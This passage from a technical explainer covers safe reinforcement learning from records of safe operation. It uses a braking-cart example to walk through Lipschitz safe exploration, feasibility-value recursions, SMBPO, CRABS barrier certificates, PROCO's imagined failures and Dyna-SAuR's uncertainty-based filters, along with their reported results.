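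To limit the possible outcomes, Bıyık and colleagues assume that the dynamics are *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that similar states and actions lead to similar results. If the agent has seen action a′ take it from s′ to s″, the result of action a in state s must lie within

L_s · distance(s, s′) + L_a · distance(a, a′)

of s″. The constants L_s and L_a limit how quickly outcomes can diverge, and the engineer must know them beforehand. Each recorded transition gives one such region, and the true outcome must lie where all the regions overlap.

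In one of their simulated tasks, a robot jumps along a line where the ground is firm between positions −3 and 3. Beyond that, increasingly deep mud shortens its jumps, until at 9 it cannot move at all. Here L_s is 3 and L_a is 1. Suppose the robot knows that a jump of −3 takes it from position 3 to position 0. Position 4 is 1 unit away and L_s is 3, so the same jump from there must land within 3 units of 0, on firm ground. The robot can conclude that position 4 is safe without having been there. From position 5, the jump could land anywhere between −6 and 6, so the robot cannot yet rule out getting stuck.

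Each position that passes joins the safe set, so jumps from other positions can land there. With this one jump and its mirror image, the safe set grows to span −4.5 to 4.5. To expand it further, the robot needs new data. If it jumps by −3 from position 4, it lands at 1.5, because the mud shortens the jump. The same jump from position 5 must then land between −1.5 and 4.5, so position 5 is safe too.

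Bıyık and colleagues choose the action they expect to reduce uncertainty about all outcomes the most per step needed to try it. In the mud, their method expanded the safe set faster than choosing safe actions at random, while a robot that ignored safety got stuck after a few jumps. In a second task, with hills instead of mud, no method found the largest possible safe set within 600 actions.

The guarantee applies only when the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also fails if L_s or L_a is too small. Recorded transitions give a lower bound on these constants but cannot rule out larger values. Setting the constants too high is safe but slows exploration. Both tasks had a single state variable, and the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of variables.

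More recent methods use the same idea but bound the possible outcomes differently. The drone filter in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) calculates every state the drone might reach after an action. It accepts the action only if none of these states touches an obstacle and the drone could return from each of them to its present state. Since the drone is safe at launch, each accepted action keeps it safe. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), an exploration plan must end in a known safe set under every model of the dynamics that still fits the data.

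For the cart, the known safe states are those in the careful driver's record, where v² ≤ 4d. From 10 metres at 8 m/s, full braking brings the cart back into this region after 6 metres, when it is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. Full braking eventually does the same from every recoverable state, so a filter that models its effect correctly could accept the whole recoverable set. But gentle braking, at 2 m/s², reduces v² and 4d by the same amount for every metre travelled, so a cart that starts outside the recorded region never gets back in. If the filter models only gentle braking, the return rule accepts no states outside that region.

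### Where a safe record leaves the model without data

The rule that braking equals 5u fits the driver's record perfectly, because the driver never pressed the pedal beyond 0.4 and so never braked harder than 2 m/s². With the pedal fully pressed, the rule predicts 5 m/s², but the real brakes reach only 4 m/s². A filter that relies on the rule will accept a cart 10 metres from the wall at 9.5 m/s, because the predicted stopping distance is 9 metres. The cart needs 11.3 metres, so it hits the wall at 3.2 m/s.

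The filter effectively uses the rule v² ≤ 10d, and more of the driver's data would again not reveal the mistake. With the transition model, the mistake comes from a lack of hard braking in the data rather than a lack of unsafe states.

Data on hard braking is much easier to collect. The engineer can drive the cart at 5 m/s and press the pedal fully while it is still 20 metres from the wall. Even if pressing harder could not raise the deceleration above 2 m/s², the cart would stop within 6.3 metres. The engineer can therefore measure the true limit of 4 m/s² without an accident. On a uniform floor, the same limit applies close to the wall, where the test would be dangerous.

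This works only if the engineer knows what to test. Cao and Bansal simulated a car driving over a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Earlier filters that relied on the learned model reacted too late, and the car collided. An engineer who tested the brakes elsewhere on the track would not have found the problem.

A model trained on a careful driver's data can also be wrong about situations it has seen. The driver always slows down near the wall, so a flexible model might learn that carts slow down near walls, whatever the brakes are doing. It would predict the driver's data well but wrongly predict that a coasting cart will stop in time. Random actions, like those Dalal and colleagues used, help because they don't depend on the machine's position.

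*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) found a similar error in *world models*, transition models that predict future scenes, in this case as video from a car's camera. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, had learned from recordings in which almost every risky situation ended safely. The researchers gave each model an image taken about half a second before a real crash, along with the path the car actually followed. Across 100 such scenes, Vista predicted 9 collisions and GEM predicted 12. Often the predicted car left the given path, for example by stopping, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

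The researchers then trained a new model on ordinary driving and more than 6,000 clips of real crashes. It predicted a collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. It also wrongly predicted a collision in 8% of 50 harmless clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for the older models. The new model had trained on footage from this collection and used a modified loss, so the crash clips may not explain all of the improvement.

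The difference affected the choice of action. In six trials with a real van, a dummy pedestrian crossed the road, and each model was used to help choose between braking and driving on. Before the dummy moved, the choice was right every time with Vista and in 90% of cases with the new model. Once the dummy was crossing, the choice was to brake every time with the new model, but in only 30% of cases with Vista.

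The new model needed recorded crashes, which most engineers lack. *SAFER* (2026) collects failures in a driving simulator, using partly trained agents and deliberate disturbances. An expert judges every state the agents visit. The world model learns from the failures to predict collisions. For a physical machine, the simulator has to reproduce the dynamics accurately near the point of failure, where records of safe operation provide the least data for checking it.

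## Checking further ahead and allowing for errors in the model

The one-step test in the cart example worked because v² ≤ 8d already describes the recoverable set. For most machines, nobody can write down such a rule. An engineer who has a transition model and a definition of the failure states can try to compute the recoverable set by working backwards from the failures.

### Carrying danger back from failure states

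Let h(s) be a number that is positive in failure states and negative in all others. The *feasibility value* of a state is

V(s) = min over policies of ( max over all times t of h(sₜ) ), starting from s.

The maximum selects the worst moment of a run, and the minimum selects the policy whose worst moment is least bad. V(s) is positive when every policy eventually fails, so the recoverable set consists of the states where V(s) ≤ 0.

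Trying every policy is impossible, but the value also obeys a recursion that involves only one transition at a time. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, give its simplest form. Let i(s) be 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere, and let s′ be the state that follows s under action a. Then

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min over a′ of b(s′, a′).

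A state-action pair is unsafe (b = 1) if the state is already a failure, or if the next state offers only unsafe actions.

Suppose the cart chooses its braking rate every half-second, and reaching the wall at 4 m/s is a failure state. At 2.5 metres from the wall and 6 m/s, even full braking leads to that state, so every action is unsafe. At 6 metres and 8 m/s, full braking leads to 2.5 metres and 6 m/s, and gentler braking is worse, so every action is unsafe there too. Coasting from 10 metres at 8 m/s leads to 6 metres and 8 m/s, so the recursion marks coasting as unsafe three steps before the cart would hit the wall. Full braking from 10 metres at 8 m/s is safe, because it leads to 6.5 metres and 6 m/s, from which the cart can stop.

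Once b is correct, the filter needs to look only one step ahead, as it did with the rule v² ≤ 8d. An action with b = 0 always leads to a state where another action with b = 0 is available, so an agent whose filter picks only such actions never reaches a failure state.

The recursion has a false solution, b = 1 everywhere, in which every pair is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution describes a set of states in which the machine can stay safe for ever and which it cannot enter from outside. They rule out the false solution by training on a few pairs that they know to be safe. A single safe state can make many others safe. If a cart standing 2 metres from the wall is safe, the recursion also makes safe every state from which the cart could get there without a collision.

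A safe-only record contains no failure states, so setting b = 0 for every recorded pair also satisfies the recursion, and the resulting classifier again accepts everything. A transition model can supply the starting points that the recursion lacks by predicting transitions into failure states that the machine never entered.

Many methods add a discount factor γ below 1, which gives the recursion a unique solution. Xue and colleagues use this version:

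Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

Castellano and colleagues warn that discounting makes the value less accurate. Let h be +1 in failure states and −1 elsewhere. If the machine can delay failure from a state for at most k steps, that state has the value 2γᵏ − 1. This value turns negative at k = 7 when γ = 0.9, and at k = 69 when γ = 0.99, so the state is wrongly labelled safe.

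### How far ahead the model has to predict

To learn that a state is unrecoverable, an algorithm has to connect it to a failure through predicted transitions. A short chain of predictions may end before the failure, but a long one accumulates errors because each prediction is the input to the next. This *compounding error* gets worse when the predicted states drift away from the model's training data.

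For example, suppose a model overestimates the cart's full braking by 1 m/s². After half a second, its predicted distance to the wall is 0.125 metres too large. After two seconds, the error is 2 metres, sixteen times as much, because each step of the prediction starts from a speed that is already too low.

In 2021 Thomas and colleagues based an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) on this trade-off. They assumed, as Zhang and colleagues later did, that an unrecoverable state leads to failure within a fixed number of steps, H*. The assumption suits a car, which can stop within seconds, better than a cooling system with a slow leak.

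SMBPO has no separate filter. It gives the agent a reward of −C at every step after a failure and chooses C large enough to make failure unattractive. An agent that takes an unsafe action can collect at most the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps before the penalty begins. An agent that stays safe gets at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. Safe actions are therefore always worth more if

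[ r_max (1 − γ^H*) − C γ^H* ] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ),

which gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 for a horizon of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and 151 for 500. It has to grow exponentially with the horizon because discounting gives distant failures so little weight.

The inequality assumes the agent knows the true dynamics. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues require *calibration*, meaning that the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent then values each action by its worst predicted outcome. If at least one action has a worst-case value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest such value is safe.

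The algorithm they tested departs from this theory. It uses several neural networks trained on the same data, an *ensemble*, and treats their different predictions as the set of possible outcomes. It averages over the networks because taking the worst case was too cautious and hindered exploration. On four simulated robots, with predictions ten steps ahead, SMBPO earned at least as much reward as methods without a model and had a fraction of their violations. This showed that a model can reduce the number of accidents an agent needs to learn from, but SMBPO still had some violations, and its first data came from random actions.

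### Certifying a region before entering it

Luo and Ma, in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), aimed for no violations at all, including during training. Their method, CRABS, learns a *barrier certificate* for the current policy. This is a function g that meets three conditions:

1. g is at least zero in the starting state.
2. g is negative in every failure state.
3. If g(s) ≥ 0, then g is also at least zero in every next state that the model considers possible under the policy.

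A policy that starts where g ≥ 0 never leaves that region, and the region contains no failures. For a driver who always brakes at 2 m/s², g = 4d − v² is a certificate, since braking at that rate leaves g unchanged.

Uncertainty in the model makes the certified region smaller. Suppose the model's estimate of the cart's deceleration under full braking ranges from 3 to 5 m/s². The certificate must hold for the weakest brakes in that range, so for a policy of full braking it can cover only states with v² ≤ 6d. If new data narrow the range to between 3.9 and 4.1 m/s², the region grows to v² ≤ 7.8d. Luo and Ma give this as one reason their region expands during training. They also add a term to the training loss that penalizes each new certificate for excluding states that the previous one covered.

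To explore, CRABS adds noise to the policy's actions and checks each one against the certificate. If none of the sampled actions passes, it uses the certified policy itself. The agent therefore collects new data inside the region. It then retrains the model and looks for a larger certificate.

The method works without recorded accidents, but its starting policy must already be safe, even if that policy gets almost no reward. The engineer must also specify the failure states and write a continuous function that marks them. The guarantee requires a calibrated model, which Luo and Ma approximate with an ensemble.

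Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart, with two to four state variables. In three of them, the highest rewards lie close to the safety limit. One task rewards the agent for holding a pendulum at the largest angle where its motor can still balance it, about 24 degrees, so a small overshoot makes a fall unavoidable. CRABS had no violations in four runs on each task. The other methods had at least 80 unsafe episodes on the pendulum and several hundred on some tasks, although two of them also received 40,000 steps of earlier data that included unsafe behaviour. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a hand-written function, there were many violations.

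An ordinary algorithm with no safety mechanism earned higher rewards than CRABS on both tasks with a cart. Luo and Ma kept the tasks small because a model of a system with many variables needs far more data before its long-range predictions become useful.

### PROCO: imagined failures from a description of the danger

CRABS can improve its model by acting. Xue and colleagues consider the harder case of an agent that must learn entirely from an existing record with few or no violations. Their method, PROCO, adds imagined failures to the record and then runs an existing safe-learning algorithm.

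They justify its design with a bound on the feasibility value of an unrecoverable state. Let t be the number of steps to failure, δ a limit on the model's error at each step, and K a constant that converts this error into an error in h. With h again equal to +1 or −1, and a failure that is certain to occur at step t, the bound is

V ≥ 2γᵗ − 1 − γᵗ t K δ.

The algorithm detects the danger only if the value is positive. With γ = 0.99, K = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.43 for a failure five steps away but −0.10 for one ten steps away. A better model would reduce δ. PROCO also reduces t, by treating states close to a failure as failures.

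The method has four stages:

1. It trains seven transition models on the safe record and keeps the five that predict held-out transitions best.
2. A language model writes a cost function, a short program that labels a state safe or unsafe. The prompt describes the state variables and the danger, and asks for a more cautious rule than the description.
3. Starting from recorded states, the learned models simulate what happens when the policy acts with some random noise. PROCO keeps the simulated runs that contain a violation and discards the rest.
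4. PROCO relabels the original record with the cautious cost function and learns the feasibility value from both sources. For imagined transitions it uses the worst next state that any of the models predicts.

Xue and colleagues keep 100 real unsafe samples for each task. In the second stage, the cost function should flag all of them and between 10% and 30% of the safe record. If it fails this check, the language model receives the results and tries again, up to ten times.

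In one task, a robot must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first program flagged any state within 0.3 metres of a hazard or 0.45 metres of a pillar, which was only 2% of the safe record. The second used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

The example of a walking robot with a speed limit shows why the unsafe samples matter. A threshold 5% below the limit flagged 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, and one 10% below flagged 99, so the language model lowered the threshold to 15% below. The speed is recorded at the end of each time step, and the robot may have moved faster during the step. Safe samples alone could not have revealed this mismatch between the written rule and the recorded speed.

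### What PROCO gains and gives up

Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the training data for 17 simulated tasks. In 12, a robot moves around hazards, and in the other five, a robot must stay below a speed limit. They added PROCO to three existing algorithms, including FISOR, which optimises for reward in states it classifies as recoverable and for fewer violations elsewhere. The table gives averages over all tasks. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, so a "safe" policy can still commit occasional violations.

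| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |

FISOR was designed to separate recoverable from unrecoverable states, but without unsafe examples it could not, and it optimized only for reward. Restoring a random 10% of the unsafe data left its average cost at about 7. With PROCO and the same data, the cost was about 0.75.

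The policies became safer but lost much of their reward. In the two tasks where a car-like robot must press the correct button, the safe policies had rewards of −0.03 and 0.00, on a scale where 0 is the lowest return in the data and 1 is the highest. These policies may be safe mostly because they achieve very little. Two running robots with speed limits did better, with rewards of about 0.5 and no measured violations.

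Xue and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The counts of safe tasks below follow from their results for each task.

| Version of FISOR with PROCO | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| no transition model, only relabelling | 0.19 | 1.27 | 7 |
| no relabelling of the record | 0.17 | 1.01 | 9 |
| no random noise in simulated runs | 0.14 | 0.86 | 10 |
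| no request for extra caution | 0.17 | 1.51 | 10 |
| no check of the cost function | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 |
| imagined data also used to learn rewards and the policy | 0.05 | 0.58 | 13 |

Relabelling alone reduced FISOR's average cost from 10.70 to 1.27, so much of the benefit does not require a transition model. The cautious cost function labels part of the safe record as unsafe, which gives the algorithm two classes to separate. The model still helps, raising the number of safe tasks from 7 to 15.

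Only the version with no check used none of the 100 unsafe samples, and it was safe on eight tasks. Safe data alone could probably support a better result, because that version also dropped the check on the share of safe states flagged, which needs no unsafe data.

PROCO's simulated runs normally last one step. With two steps, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 0.87, and with five it rose to 4.41. The five-step version was safe on all five speed-limit tasks and on none of the other 12. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the accuracy of the model, which learned the speed-limit tasks more easily. Looking further ahead therefore helps only if the predictions stay accurate enough.

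Short simulated runs are also limited because they start from recorded states. Suppose the cost function flags a moving cart within 1 metre of the wall. The careful driver's record includes a cart at 1.5 metres and 2.4 m/s. Coasting for half a second would take it to 0.3 metres, so PROCO can learn that coasting there is dangerous. But no single step from a recorded state 10 metres away comes near the wall, so what PROCO learns about a cart there moving at 8 m/s depends on how the neural network extrapolates. This matters more for a filter that has to supervise a faster policy than for PROCO's own policies, which imitate the recorded actions.

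The cost function must also be computable from the recorded variables. Xue and colleagues say that PROCO cannot yet work from images, and that a human expert, rather than a language model, could write the cost function.

### Dyna-SAuR: treating uncertainty as a failure

PROCO handles disagreement between models by assuming the worst prediction. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, go further and forbid the agent to enter regions where the model is uncertain. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains an ensemble of seven networks and measures how uncertain its predictions are because of a lack of data, as opposed to randomness in the environment. Let U(s, a) be this uncertainty and λ a threshold. The filter tries to keep the machine in the set

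{ s : some policy avoids failure and keeps U ≤ λ for T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ },

where δ is now the accepted probability of leaving. This is the recoverable set with a second kind of failure added. The horizon T is finite because, with unbounded random disturbances, no policy can promise to avoid failure for ever.

Eisele and colleagues train the filter by reinforcement learning inside the model, so its mistakes do no damage. It receives a reward of 1 for each step within the limits and −1/(1 − γ) when it leaves them, which ends the run. A run that lasts T steps then has the total discounted reward

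(1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, this ranges from −100 for leaving at once to 100 for never leaving. Another term penalises the filter for blocking more actions than necessary.

For each state, the filter outputs a flat boundary through the space of actions and permits everything on one side of it. For a cart with one action, the boundary is a minimum braking rate. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

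The process then repeats. The agent trains its policy with the filter on, in the model and in the real environment, and the new transitions go into the model's training data. The next model's predictions have low uncertainty in more states, so the next filter can allow more.

The method was tested on two simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. In one, a cart balancing a pole had to reach a goal at position 4.1 without passing the end of the track at 4.8 or letting the pole tilt more than about 24 degrees. In the other, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six actions had to walk without falling or jumping too high. Once the robot is in the air, no action can keep a jump from breaking the height limit, so the filter has to act before take-off.

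Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run on the cart task. On both tasks it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods. Its reward was higher than that of the other safe methods on the cart task and about equal to the best of them on the walking task. A similar model-based method with no safety mechanism got a higher reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

These failure counts exclude the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. They gathered 30,000 steps for the cart task and 4,000,000 for the walking task, using controllers that kept the machine balanced while random actions replaced every second command. The walking task needed so many because the filter has to predict the effects of a wide range of combinations of six actions in each state. Eisele and colleagues point out that logged data from another source could replace this stage.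 A careful driver's log would be a poor substitute, however, because its actions vary so little.

### Is uncertainty another one-class score?

An ensemble's uncertainty is much like the scores of one-class methods. It is usually low near the training data and high far away, and Dyna-SAuR sets the uncertainty threshold from that data. A filter that rejected every uncertain action and checked nothing else would be a one-class filter on state-action pairs.

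But a prediction can have low uncertainty even in a state the machine has never visited. If the ensemble has learned how the brakes work, its members may make similar predictions for a cart at 10 metres and 8 m/s, although the careful driver never drove that fast there. The filter also checks low-uncertainty predictions for failure, so with a correct model of the brakes it rejects the cart 1 metre from the wall at 3.5 m/s, which a distance-based method may accept.

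The uncertainty estimate has to be high wherever the model is wrong enough to hide a failure. It can be too high elsewhere, though this causes false alarms. Eisele and colleagues checked this on the cart task, using models from the first five rounds of one run. They compared predictions with the true next states on two grids of 81 by 81 states, with 32 actions in each. Every prediction the method classed as certain had an error below 0.01. Many predictions it classed as uncertain were also accurate, so the estimate was cautious.

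This is encouraging, but the check covered only single-step errors on two slices of a four-dimensional state space, and the initial data already included many random actions. Eisele and colleagues did no similar check for the walking robot. They also needed the simulator to provide the true next state outside the training data for the comparison, which a record of only safe examples cannot do.

An ensemble can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low, because all its members may generalise in the same way. If every member learns from the careful driver's log that braking equals 5u, they all overestimate full braking by the same amount. The uncertainty is then close to zero, and the filter accepts unrecoverable speeds. A wet floor causes the same problem if the record does not include the state of the floor, since every member receives the same incomplete description.

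A filter like Dyna-SAuR's still needs an assumption to make up for the missing examples. It relies on wrong predictions looking uncertain, rather than on unsafe states looking unfamiliar, as a one-class filter does. Its assumption is easier to test, because an engineer can collect wrong predictions without an accident, for instance by braking hard far from the wall.

New data can also widen the permitted region, whereas refitting a one-class filter to the states it accepted tends to shrink it. If the model's predictions are certain for braking up to b m/s², the filter can permit every state from which braking at b would stop the cart, v² ≤ 2bd. With the driver's braking of 2 m/s², the speed limit at 10 metres is 6.3 m/s. It rises to 7.7 m/s once the model has learned about braking at 3 m/s², and to the true limit of 8.9 m/s at 4 m/s². The cart can collect this data without coming close to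 hitting the wall.

The region grows only if the filter permits actions slightly beyond the existing data. If the model's predictions were certain only for exact repetitions of past actions, the agent would never collect anything new. Growth therefore depends on the estimate being right just outside the data, where the engineer could not have checked it.

The ban on uncertainty can also block useful tests, such as pressing the brake pedal fully at 5 m/s while the wall is still 20 metres away. A filter based on the worst predicted outcome would allow this test, because the cart stops in time even with the weakest braking the model predicts. However, that filter works only if the true outcome lies within the range of predictions, whereas the ban only requires detecting that the model is uncertain.

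In the cart task, the region where the model was certain began far from the goal and eventually reached it. The walking robot learned a gait that was absent from the initial data, but its region of certainty grew less and its reward stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues consider it a limitation that the region expands slowly in systems with many variables. Because the policy is optimized for reward and not for finding informative states, they suggest adding exploration aimed at improving the model.
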